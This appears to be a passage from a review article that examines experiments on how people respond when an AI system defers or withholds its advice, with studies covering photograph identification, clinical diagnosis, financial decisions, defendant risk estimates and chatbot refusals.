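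After the task, participants rated their satisfaction and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence in their own ability to do the task.

| | Deferred photographs, informed | Deferred photographs, uninformed | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Knowing about the deferral made no detectable difference to any of the three measures. After adjustment for age, education, attitude to algorithms and other characteristics, the informed group got 0.04 more photographs right out of 20, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers excluded 13 people who failed an attention check or gave the wrong answer about whether an AI had passed them photographs.

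Both groups with deferred photographs did far better than the group with random ones. The uninformed group did not know that an AI had chosen its photographs, so the improvement must have come from the photographs themselves. The system had found photographs that people recognise well. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the deferred photographs.

The uninformed group also comes close to a group working without AI, because its members did not know one was involved, so this comparison is more useful than the one in the wildlife experiment. On these photographs, the assumption behind evaluations that use archived answers more or less held. Together, the AI and the informed participants were 80.0% accurate, against 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. These figures imply that the system passed about one photograph in six to people, so even a 3.5-point change in their accuracy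 due to the message would have moved the combined figure by only about 0.6 points.

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that deferral raises people's self-efficacy, which makes them more accurate and more satisfied. Their statistical analysis fits that account, but they asked about self-efficacy only after participants had finished. Someone who has just recognised most of 20 photographs will probably feel capable, so greater accuracy may have raised self-efficacy. Greater accuracy may also explain the greater satisfaction, since one question asked participants how satisfied they were with their performance.

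### Whether the two results conflict

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is chance. Individual scores in the study by Hemmer and colleagues varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the informed group's lead of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about four points, so the true effect of the message could be anywhere from a loss of about three points to a gain of about five. The corresponding range for the wildlife experiment is a gain of 1.7 to 5.3 points. The two ranges overlap a great deal, and chance could easily produce the gap between the two estimates.

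An experiment with about 65 people in each group would miss a true effect of 3.5 points more often than it would detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, Hemmer and colleagues would have needed about 180 people in each of the two groups. They calculated their sample size in advance, but for an overall test of all three groups. The study was easily large enough to detect the 17-point difference between deferred and random photographs.

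The wildlife experiment was more precise because it compared each person with themselves across all four screens, so differences between people, such as eyesight, did not blur the result. But this design also meant that participants saw marked and unmarked photographs side by side, and could have taken a missing message as a sign that a photograph was easy. Nobody in the study by Hemmer and colleagues could have done this, because the uninformed group never learned that such messages existed. That study found little or no effect, as we would expect if the 3.5 points came mainly from people relaxing on unmarked photographs.

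The choice of cases could also explain the difference. The message in the wildlife experiment reduced people's errors by about 8%, from 41.6% of answers to 38.1%. In the other study, the uninformed group got only 16.3% of photographs wrong. The same proportional reduction there would have raised accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, close to the observed 0.8. A message that removes the same share of errors will raise accuracy less when the system hands people cases they already find easy.

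People may also have understood the two messages differently. In the wildlife experiment, participants had described the model's strengths and weaknesses just before starting, so they probably took "AI model deferred" to mean that the model was struggling. Hemmer and colleagues told people that the AI would pass on some photographs, but not why it would do so or how accurate it was. Those participants might have seen this as an ordinary division of labour. Taking it as a warning would have been a mistake, since these photographs were easier for people than average.

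People may also take being handed a case as a compliment. Hemmer and colleagues based their predictions partly on management research, in which employees often work better and are more satisfied when a supervisor delegates tasks to them. They found no sign of this effect in their own data, where the informed group's self-efficacy was very slightly lower than the uninformed group's and its satisfaction was almost identical. If the message made some people feel trusted and others anxious, the two reactions cancelled out.

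Chance and the easier photographs are enough to explain why the two studies differ, so neither has to be wrong. People may also have relaxed on unmarked photographs. This is harder to dismiss than the idea that they felt flattered or warned, and it matters more to system designers because it would mean that the wildlife experiment overstates the benefit of marking every deferred case. A small benefit is still plausible when the threshold rule defers cases that are hard for everyone, but a message has less room to help when learning to defer gives people cases they are good at.

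### The lack of replications

No direct replication of either experiment appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026. In August 2026, Pesenti and colleagues wrote that only "a handful" of studies deal specifically with the psychology of learning to defer. They discuss both experiments but mention no replication of either. Two months later, Wolczynski and colleagues called the literature on how people respond to abstention small. The work they cite is mainly about chatbots that refuse requests for safety reasons or express uncertainty when people search for information.

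Newer experiments on deferral have not varied the message alone. Pesenti and colleagues changed the mix of galaxy photographs that people received. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who saw a deferral message with clinicians still working without the AI, on the same set of deferred judgements. But the first group also saw any scores that the AI had not withheld, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the message and the scores. Neither study can therefore confirm or overturn the 3.5 points.

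A useful replication would put people in separate groups, one that sees the message on every deferred case and one that is never told about an AI. It would include both cases that are hard for everyone and cases that suit people, and record viewing times and both kinds of error. Hemmer and colleagues also recommended testing messages that explain why the AI passed a case on, which would show how much the effect depends on how people interpret the deferral. If scores varied as much as they did among those participants, detecting an effect of 1.4 points would require more than 1,000 people in each group.

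## Clinicians told that the AI abstains, compared with clinicians working without AI

In a study of 259 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed when the AI abstained, against 31% when they worked without AI. They gave no more needless treatments when the AI abstained. The result matters to hospitals considering software that sometimes withholds its advice, because most estimates of the benefit assume that clinicians who see the words "the model defers to you" decide as well as they would without any AI.

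### Benefits calculated from separate readings

In 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital had 40 clinicians read the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings with AI, a clinician who had been right without help gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The researchers identified the range of AI scores in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and 16 scans fell in that range. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on those scans would cut the number of misled readings from 132 to 77 and total errors from 290 to 265.

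No clinician in that study used a system that hid some diagnoses and showed others. For the 16 scans, the researchers substituted the answers the same people gave in the round without AI. The reduction of 25 errors is out of 640 readings (16 scans by 40 people), so it would disappear if learning that the AI had abstained made clinicians four percentage points less accurate on those scans.

Some estimates have more room for error. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) combined physicians' and a model's separate readings of chest X-rays for signs of a severe lung condition. If the model had deferred the cases it was unsure about to physicians and decided the rest, accuracy would have been 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for the model alone and 80.8% for physicians alone. Physicians were about ten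 percentage points more accurate than the model on the X-rays it would have deferred, so they could do several points worse on those X-rays than they did in the archived readings and deferring would still be more accurate than leaving every case to the model.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) also simulated the clinicians. The study used records of emergency patients at two American hospitals to train one model to predict either a bad outcome soon after arrival or a return visit within 30 days of discharge. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions that it rated as likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulated clinicians changed the decision in the record only if the first model predicted something worse than they had. When it did, they always changed the decision for patients who were elderly, had a severe complaint,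 took many medicines or had several chronic conditions, and changed it 20% of the time for everyone else.

The results were mixed. Brown and colleagues scored each approach by how often it would rank a patient with a bad outcome above a patient without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For discharge decisions at the first hospital, the clinicians' recorded decisions scored 0.905. Showing every prediction lowered the score to 0.814, while the best auditor raised it to 0.914. At the second hospital, the best auditor scored 0.917, slightly below the 0.927 for clinicians alone. The model was better than the clinicians at both hospitals when patients first arrived, so hiding its predictions lost some of that benefit.

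Under these rules, hiding a prediction leaves the recorded decision unchanged, so the simulation cannot detect any effect of hiding it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert.

### How the researchers chose what to withhold

Jabbour and colleagues first posted their study as *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* in August 2025 and have since revised it. Clinicians from hospitals in nine US states each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from a set of 45 cases based on real patients. They used the medical history, examination findings, blood tests and chest X-ray to rate how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each contributing, then chose treatments. The standard treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for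 COPD.

All the clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's scores and 134 to see the message in place of some scores. The message replaced at least one score for three of the six patients.

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by hand, using the true diagnoses rather than the model's uncertainty. They knew the diagnoses because at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record. From the model's 135 predictions (three for each of the 45 patients), they picked 28 to withhold, on which it was right only about 10% of the time. It was right on 91% of the other 107, which both groups saw. This let the researchers study how people respond to abstention without building a system that abstains at the right moments.

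A working system would have to find those moments without knowing the diagnoses. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that abstain when uncertain, using intensive care patients who could have several conditions at once. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence scores in medical AI, they found that abstention did harm for rarer conditions because the models' confidence was very inaccurate for particular conditions, even when it looked accurate on average.

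Hand-picking also made the alternative to abstention look unusually bad. A model that is unsure about a yes-or-no question should still be right at least half the time, but these 28 predictions were wrong about nine times in ten, so hiding them helped nearly as much as hiding predictions could. The comparison between abstention and no AI doesn't have this problem, because clinicians don't see the 28 predictions in either condition.

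To continue, clinicians had to pass a comprehension check by correctly answering a three-option question, confirming that an abstention implied nothing either way about the patient. The check ruled out complete ignorance of what the message meant, but someone can pass a three-option question by elimination and still react differently 15 minutes later when viewing a patient's X-ray with one score missing.

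### Needless treatments and missed treatments

The table covers only the 28 judgements that the second version withheld.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | AI abstains, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given needlessly (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
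| Diagnoses missed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed (false positives) | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions cost clinicians 12 points of accuracy on treatment, and abstention recovered five of them. To see why it recovered no more, take 200 of these decisions, half about patients who need the treatment and half about patients who don't, which is close to the real mix. Clinicians without AI would miss 31 needed treatments and give 40 needless ones, for 71 errors. With the wrong predictions on screen they would make 96 errors. With the message they would make 83, because needless treatments fall back to 41 while missed ones stay at 42. (The study estimated each rate separately, so these totals don't exactly reproduce the accuracy figures in the table.)

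Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed treatment is twice as bad as a needless one, the 200 decisions carry 102 points of harm without AI, 137 with wrong predictions and 125 with the abstention message. Abstention is still clearly better than showing a prediction that is nearly always wrong, but it is worse than no AI on these judgements. The evaluations that use archived answers would have predicted no difference between abstention and no AI.

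The statistical support for this is uneven. In the August 2025 version, treatment accuracy was 64% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 58% with abstention. Wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy and increased needless treatments. Missed treatments were significantly more common with abstention than without AI. The difference in overall accuracy between abstention and no AI was not significant, but a gap of six or seven points is too large for that result to be evidence that accuracy fully recovered.

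The researchers compared each group that used AI with clinicians working without it. Unfortunately, they did not test the two AI groups against each other, even though assignment to those groups was random. Each AI group gave somewhat more than 450 answers on the withheld judgements. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce the five-point difference between them in treatment accuracy, but would rarely produce the nine-point difference in diagnostic accuracy.

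The message did much better on diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome. Accuracy returned to 62%, one percentage point below the level without AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* cites the study as showing that clinicians told of an abstention "miss more diagnoses and treatments than with no model at all". The study supports this for treatments, but its evidence on diagnoses is weaker. The original abstract described the increases as 18% for missed diagnoses and 35% for missed treatments. These are relative increases, equivalent to 7 and 11 percentage points.

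### The effect on all of a patient's treatments

The version with abstention still showed 107 predictions, most of which were right. On those, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians without AI, 81% for those who saw every score and 83% for those using the version with abstention. Combining these with the withheld predictions, in proportion to the size of each set, gives about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention.

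On the same basis, clinicians would miss about 20% of needed treatments without AI and 21% with the abstaining version, while needless treatments would fall from about 26% to 20%. Missed treatments change little overall because the message increased them on the withheld judgements, but clinicians missed slightly fewer on the judgements where they saw a score (11%, against 15% without AI). These figures are rough and depend on the researchers having removed nearly all the bad predictions by hand. If an ordinary system showed clinicians more of those predictions, some of the gain would disappear.

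The extra missed treatments would also affect different patients from those who benefit. A patient whose pneumonia is hard for the model to assess may go without antibiotics, and that patient gains nothing when another patient avoids unnecessary steroids.

### Clinician type, experience with AI and perceived difficulty

About a quarter of the participants were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians. Wrong predictions reduced their diagnostic accuracy much more than physicians'. Their accuracy was 68% without AI, 45% with wrong predictions and 59% when the AI abstained, compared with 64%, 58% and 62% for physicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small. They suggest that physicians learn to question outside opinions more, or that nurse practitioners and physician assistants are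 less confident in their own judgement.

Experience with AI did not clearly help clinicians stay accurate when the AI gave wrong predictions or abstained. The 78 clinicians who had used AI in their work were right on 64% of diagnoses without it, 55% with wrong predictions and 64% with abstention. For the other 181, the figures were 65%, 55% and 62%. The groups may have differed in missed diagnoses. Wrong predictions did not increase these among experienced users (40% without AI and 39% with the predictions), but did among the others (39% and 46%). With abstention, both groups missed more than they did without AI. However, the margins of error are about 13 points either way, and the experienced users were also older, more often male and more often physicians, so any difference may not be due to their experience with AI.

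The researchers expected the message to make patients seem harder to assess, and it did slightly. On a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4 ("very difficult"), the average rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with wrong predictions and 1.27 with abstention. The rise from 1.17 to 1.27 is equivalent to one clinician in ten moving up one step, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be close to zero. Clinicians rated the patient as a whole, so the figures don't show whether they found the condition with the withheld prediction harder to assess or the other two.

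All the averages are close to the bottom of the scale, although clinicians got more than a third of these judgements wrong even without AI. They mostly did not recognise which patients were difficult, so a message identifying the difficult judgements could in principle have given them useful information.

### Whether clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, despite the comprehension check, some clinicians may have treated an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The rates of missed treatment fit this explanation well. Clinicians who saw the abstention message missed 42% of needed treatments, and those who saw a score that wrongly marked the condition as unlikely missed 41%.

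The diagnoses also fit a lean towards "absent", which should make clinicians miss more conditions that are present and wrongly diagnose fewer that are not. When clinicians were told that the AI had abstained, their rate of missed diagnoses was seven points higher than without AI, and their rate of false diagnoses was seven points lower. They were about as good at telling patients with a condition from patients without it, but were more reluctant to diagnose.

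The rate of needless treatment is harder to explain this way. Clinicians who believed that a condition was absent should have given fewer needless treatments than they did without AI, yet the rate stayed at about 40%. They missed more necessary treatments without giving fewer needless ones, which looks more like poorer judgement than greater caution. Clinicians may have stopped giving precautionary treatment to some patients who needed it, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Doctors often treat a condition they think unlikely, just in case. Without AI, clinicians missed 39% of diagnoses but only 31% of treatments, so they must have treated some patients whose condition they had rated as unlikely. With abstention, the two figures were closer, at 46% and 42%.

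It would have been factually wrong to take the message to mean "absent". Someone who always gave the more common answer, which in patients like these is that a given condition is absent, would have been right on 68% of all judgements but only about 54% of the withheld ones. So the patient had the condition in roughly a third of all judgements and about half of the withheld ones, and an abstention was evidence of illness, as in the invented clinic with 1,000 patients. Clinicians who knew this should have treated more often. But this base rate came from the researchers' selection, and nobody told the clinicians about it.

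### Whether the remaining scores drew attention away

Jabbour and colleagues' other explanation is availability bias, the habit of judging something likely because it comes easily to mind. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure without inferring anything from the missing score. This could not have happened in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, because each photograph required only one judgement.

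This could have happened with about half of the patients in the hospital study. The 28 withheld scores belonged to 23 of the 45 patients, and clinicians still saw the other 41 scores for those patients. If attention was the problem, clinicians should have missed a withheld condition mainly when the model rated another one as likely. When it rated the others as unlikely, nothing on the screen would have explained the patient's breathlessness, so clinicians should have been more inclined to look for the missing cause. If clinicians took the message to mean "absent", they should have missed the condition about equally often in both situations. The researchers could make this comparison with their existing data, but with only 28 judgements to divide, each group would be very small.

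The scores that remained on screen provide a weaker test. If withholding one score draws extra attention to the others, clinicians with the abstaining version should have followed the remaining scores more closely than clinicians who saw every score. Diagnostic accuracy on those judgements was 86% in both groups, and treatment accuracy was 83% against 81%. These results show little sign that the remaining scores had extra influence, although most of these judgements concerned patients for whom the model withheld nothing.

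Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the message may have made clinicians reason more slowly and deliberately, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. They did not report time per patient, but the whole survey took a median of 20 minutes in the group with abstention and 19 in the other, so a large change in pace is unlikely.

The order of the cases is another possible explanation. The three patients without AI always came first, so a clinician who grew tired or hurried would have been most affected when the message appeared. This could explain some of the missed treatments in both groups that used AI, but not the difference between those groups in needless treatments, since both saw the same kinds of patients at the same stage. However, the rise in missed treatments, the study's most important finding, depends entirely on the comparison with the earlier cases.

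### The missing comparison group

Clinicians saw all the scores, no scores, or some scores with a notice in place of the rest. They never saw some scores with the rest simply left blank, so the study doesn't show whether the words "the model defers to you" caused the undertreatment or whether a blank between two other scores would have had the same effect. If the words caused it, a hospital could reword or remove them. But if the missing score caused it, removing the words could make the undertreatment worse, because nothing would then stop clinicians from reading the blank as a sign that nothing was wrong.

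Brown and colleagues propose a trial comparing clinicians who see a recommendation for every patient, for some patients and for none. It would show whether a product helps, but it would not isolate the effect of telling clinicians that the AI abstained either.

Four randomly assigned groups could separate the possibilities.

| Group | Condition on which the AI abstains | Patient's other conditions |
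|---|---|---|
| No AI | No score | No scores |
| Blank | Empty space, no notice | Scores shown |
| Message | "The model defers to you" | Scores shown |
| Message throughout | "The model defers to you" | The same message |

Comparing the message group with the blank group would measure the effect of telling clinicians that the AI abstained. The blank group should not be told about abstention beforehand, because anyone who knew of it would recognise an empty space as an abstention. Comparing the blank group with the group without AI would show the effect of a partly filled screen alone. If missed treatments rose in the message group but not when every condition carried the message, the remaining scores would be the likely cause. If they rose in both cases, clinicians would more likely be taking the message as a sign that the condition was absent.

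If a separate group of clinicians worked without AI on all nine patients, order would no longer be a problem. The trial would also need more clinicians. In the existing study, each clinician judged about four withheld conditions, about half of which were present. At those rates, the trial would need about 160 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point rise in missed treatments. If the message caused only half of the rise and the missing advice caused the rest, separating their effects would require more than 600 in each group. Showing each clinician more patients on whom the AI abstains would reduce those numbers, but clinicians who see the message on most patients may start to ignore it.

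## Experiments on how withheld advice affects trust in later advice

Two large experiments compared an AI that sometimes withholds its advice with one that always gives it, to test whether selective advice has more or less influence. Wolczynski and colleagues found no change on average, but people who considered themselves experts became more willing to accept advice than other people did. Noti and Chen found that people followed selective advice more than twice as often as constant advice, although differences in wording may explain much of that gap. Neither experiment shows the effect of a deferral message alone, because both compare whole ways of advising.

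### Eight financial decisions

Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, including 100 people with trading accounts and 100 with little say in their household's finances. They excluded anyone who failed an attention or comprehension check or whom the software flagged as a bot, which left 455 participants. Each participant made eight decisions. In one, the options for investing $5,000 for three to five years were one technology company's stock, a low-cost index fund, a savings account, cryptocurrency, or a mix of funds with a little cryptocurrency. Every decision had two sound options (here the index fund and the mix), and the others were clearly worse.

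Participants chose an option, read the AI's response, then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they were right. The 213 people in the constant-advice group got advice every time. The 242 in the selective group saw "No advice available" on two tasks picked at random from the third through sixth. On the last two tasks, the AI gave participants in both groups a sound recommendation that differed from their own choice. The researchers measured advice acceptance as how often people switched to the recommended option.

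Before starting, participants rated their own financial skill from 1 to 5. The researchers classed the 115 people who averaged about 3.7 or more as experts. This group did only slightly better at the task, getting about 79% of the first two questions right before seeing any advice, compared with 74% for everyone else.

| | Self-rated experts, constant advice | Self-rated experts, selective advice | Others, constant advice | Others, selective advice |
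|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, last two tasks | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Cognitive burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Right before advice, last two tasks | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Right at the end, last two tasks | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Right at the end, tasks three to six | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |

Acceptance was 15.1 percentage points higher with selective advice among self-rated experts and 5.3 points lower among the others. The researchers had predicted a more positive effect for experts. In their main analysis, which adjusts for confidence, response times and other factors, the estimated difference between the two effects was 1.05 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.016), equivalent to about 19 percentage points. Without the adjustments, it was 0.89 (p = 0.027).

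The evidence that experts and non-experts respond differently is stronger than the evidence about either group alone. In the main analysis, the fall among non-experts was 4.8 points, with a margin of error of about eight, so it was not significant. The unadjusted rise among experts also falls just short of significance, with a margin of error of about 16 points by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The difference between the groups was smaller and no longer significant with either of two lower cut-offs for expertise.

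Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% with either kind of advice. A company that tested both versions on a similar mix of customers would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that abstention affects nobody. Sorting users by ability wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because accuracy on the early questions did not predict how people responded to selective advice. Prior experience with AI made no clear difference in the hospital study, but such experience is not the same as confidence in one's own judgement.

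### Whether constant advice wears experts out

Selective advice seems to have kept experts' acceptance of advice from declining. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance began at 61% in the selective group and 57% in the constant-advice group. After the two groups' treatment diverged during the middle tasks, acceptance was 67% in the selective group and 41% in the constant-advice group. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline under constant advice was not quite statistically significant on its own.

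Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to cognitive burden, the effort of repeatedly weighing a recommendation against one's own judgement. After the last task, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI." Experts reported about half a point less burden with selective advice, while the others reported the same burden either way. This may be because confident people have to reconcile each recommendation with their own view, while less confident people struggle mainly with the financial question itself.

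To test this explanation, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They estimated how much selective advice reduced burden and how strongly lower burden was associated with higher acceptance, then combined the two. Among experts, the reduction in burden corresponded to a 2.3-point rise in acceptance (plausible range 0.3 to 6.2), a small part of the 15-point difference.

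The researchers nevertheless conclude that burden accounts for the effect, partly because they found almost no direct effect of selective advice once they included burden in their model. But they assumed that the direct effect was the same for experts and non-experts. A rise in one group and a fall in the other would average out to roughly zero, so this result doesn't show that burden explains most of the effect. They also measured burden afterwards, so people who had just rejected the AI's advice may have rated the AI as difficult to use for that reason. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this timing, they cannot demonstrate that burden caused the change.

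### An unusually tiresome comparison

The constant-advice group received two more pieces of advice than the selective group, both on middle tasks. In these, the AI recommended switching to the other sound option even if the participant had already chosen a sound one. Wolczynski and colleagues included these recommendations to represent the low-value advice that a selective system would hold back, but being urged to swap a good answer for an equally good one could be burdensome. In the first six tasks, the constant-advice group disagreed with the AI an average of 3.05 times, against 1.02 in the selective group. Experts may have been relieved to get less advice of any kind, or only to be spared pointless advice.

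The researchers checked whether disagreement made experts less likely to accept later advice. Among the 55 experts with constant advice, those who met more disagreements were no less likely to accept it. However, all 55 had received both of the extra recommendations, so their data can't show what happens without them. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that two additional disagreements explain the whole difference among experts.

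Among non-experts, more disagreement with the AI was associated with more acceptance of its advice later. When the researchers adjusted for the number of disagreements, the estimated fall in acceptance among non-experts became a small, non-significant rise. Non-experts with constant advice may have accepted more at the end because they were used to changing their answers, rather than because gaps in the advice made the selective group trust the AI less. A third group that received constant advice without the superfluous recommendations would help distinguish these explanations.

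### What the random gaps leave out

The researchers withheld advice at random, so their experiment isolates how people respond when they get advice only some of the time. All the advice was sound, including what was withheld. A real system would try to withhold its worst advice, so its users might justifiably come to trust the rest more. The experiment's design excludes this benefit.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond to an AI that admits uncertainty. The instructions described an adviser that offers recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you" and called its advice "high-confidence, high-value input". A participant who then saw "No advice available." could reasonably conclude that their own answer was good enough, which may especially appeal to someone who already feels like an expert. In fact, the missing advice did not indicate whether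 an answer was right, and about 27% of the selective group's initial answers in the middle tasks were wrong. Participants might have responded quite differently to a message that the AI could not work out the answer.

The selective group both received these instructions and experienced the gaps, so the main comparison cannot separate their effects. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the instructions alone did little, because experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first gap. But that comparison involves too few answers to rule out a large difference. They have somewhat better evidence against another explanation, that rarity made the advice seem more credible. Experts' ratings of their confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise detectably more than non-experts'.

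### What people gained and lost in accuracy

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of whether trust helped people, because about 62% of initial answers on the last two tasks were already correct, and switching from one correct option to the other did not improve them. The exploratory accuracy results suggest that some of the experts' extra acceptance was useful. Experts finished with 87% of these answers correct under selective advice and 78% under constant advice, although six points of that nine-point gap existed before they saw the AI's recommendation. After adjusting for whether the first answer was correct, selective advice still had a more positive effect on accuracy for experts than for the other participants (p = 0.036).

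Withholding advice lowered accuracy in the middle tasks, where final accuracy was 83% in the selective group and 91% in the constant-advice group. Across the middle and last tasks combined, experts were about equally accurate with selective advice (84%) and constant advice (83%). Selective advice lowered the other participants' accuracy from 92% to 84%, mostly because they had no advice on two tasks. Their lower acceptance of later advice contributed much less. A system that withheld only bad advice would not cause this loss of accuracy.

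### Selective advice on defendants

Noti and Chen tested a system that gave advice selectively. They recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had each judge 50 defendants' risk of breaking their release terms, first without help. One group then got no advice, a second always saw the algorithm's estimate, and a third saw it at random with a probability of 30%. A fourth group saw it only when a second model predicted that it would be more accurate than the participant's own estimate. That model, trained on estimates from an earlier experiment, was right about whether to show the algorithm's estimate 74.1% of the time.

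The score in the table below is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if they don't. For the two error rates, Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms.

| | No advice | Constant advice | Random advice | Advice chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 |
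| Advice followed exactly | not applicable | 30.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| Compliant defendants rated high risk (false positives) | 52.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% | 22.9% |
| Violators rated low risk (false negatives) | 36.3% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 51.4% |

Compared with constant advice, withholding advice in well-chosen cases raised the average score slightly, while withholding it at random lowered the score. Better choices about when to withhold advice could help much more. A fifth group saw the advice exactly when it was closer to the truth than their own estimate, which no working system could determine, and scored 0.825. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

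The average score improved only slightly, but the kinds of error changed a lot. About a third of the defendants in the data broke the terms. Per 1,000 defendants, people whose advice the model selected would wrongly rate about 100 fewer compliant defendants as high risk than people given constant advice, but would miss about 30 more violators. Selective advice is therefore better on this measure unless missing a violator is more than about three times as bad as wrongly rating a compliant defendant as high risk.

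People followed advice far more often when they did not always receive it, but their screens also differed from those of people who always did. When the model chose to advise someone, the message said that "your current prediction is likely to have high error" and urged them to improve it. People with constant advice saw no criticism. The group with random advice got a neutral message and knew that the gaps were random, yet followed the advice 68.3% of the time, so the criticism cannot be the whole explanation. But in every group that received advice only some of the time, the advice came from an "algorithmic assistant", and the screen asked people to accept it or edit their estimate. With constant advice, people could update their estimate or keep it. Noti and Chen acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of presentation from that of scarcity.

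They found a cleaner sign of a scarcity effect within the group that received random advice, where everyone saw the same wording. People who got less advice followed it more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation between people. The amount of advice also didn't depend only on chance, because the software stayed silent when a participant's estimate already matched the algorithm's. People who tended to agree with the algorithm would therefore have received less advice, and they may have been more willing to follow it anyway.

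The finance experiment is the better test of trust in later advice, because both groups received the same recommendations in the same format on the last two tasks. It found no average change, which is a reason to doubt that receiving advice less often could by itself have more than doubled acceptance among Noti and Chen's participants. However, the selective group in the finance experiment still got advice on six of the eight tasks, and much longer gaps between recommendations might have a larger effect.

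Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing any advice on a case. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. People who received no advice gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. Among people who always saw the algorithm's advice, only 2.2% of initial estimates were zero, compared with 11.0% among people who saw advice only when the model chose to show it. Constant advice had led people to imitate the algorithm even where their own judgment was better. This matters for any system that relies on people to catch the software's mistakes, because people who have learned to think like the software will tend to make the same ones.

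### When software admits that it doesn't know

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) told people that the AI was unsure. The study asked 108 people to decide whether phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from simulated software. On ambiguous phrases, the software gave one group correct suggestions, gave another wrong ones and abstained for the third. The third group had read that the software sometimes could not reach a decision.

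People rated the abstaining software about as competent and trustworthy as software that was always right and software that was wrong on a third of the phrases. This is only weak reassurance, because the ratings evidently did not depend on the quality of the suggestions. Accuracy on the ambiguous phrases, however, was 76% with correct suggestions, 69% with abstention and 42% with wrong suggestions. More than half of the people who received wrong suggestions said that the software had not influenced them.

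Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether declining some questions makes a chatbot's other answers more believable. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, they showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared chatbot responses. The chatbot declined none, two or four of the questions, and half of the answers it gave were false. People rated its answers as no more accurate, and the chatbot as no more confident in them, when it declined some questions than when it answered every question. Declining had not removed the false answers, so people had little reason to trust the remaining answers more. They might still learn to trust a chatbot whose refusals did remove false answers.

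People were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Giving a reason such as conflicting information raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when the chatbot refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times. Overall ratings of the chatbot did not depend on how often it refused. As in the finance experiment, however, the response depended on the person. People with a strong need for definite answers rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the ones that did.

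Partial answers may cause less irritation. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals of possibly harmful requests and found that giving general information without usable detail more than halved negative reactions, compared with a flat refusal. The study did not measure whether people trusted later answers more.

An admission of doubt can greatly change how much people rely on the answer it accompanies. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 88% for answers that began "I'm sure it's". In Nahar and colleagues' study, people rated the chatbot as much less confident when it declined a question, but its refusal did not change how they judged its answers to the other questions.

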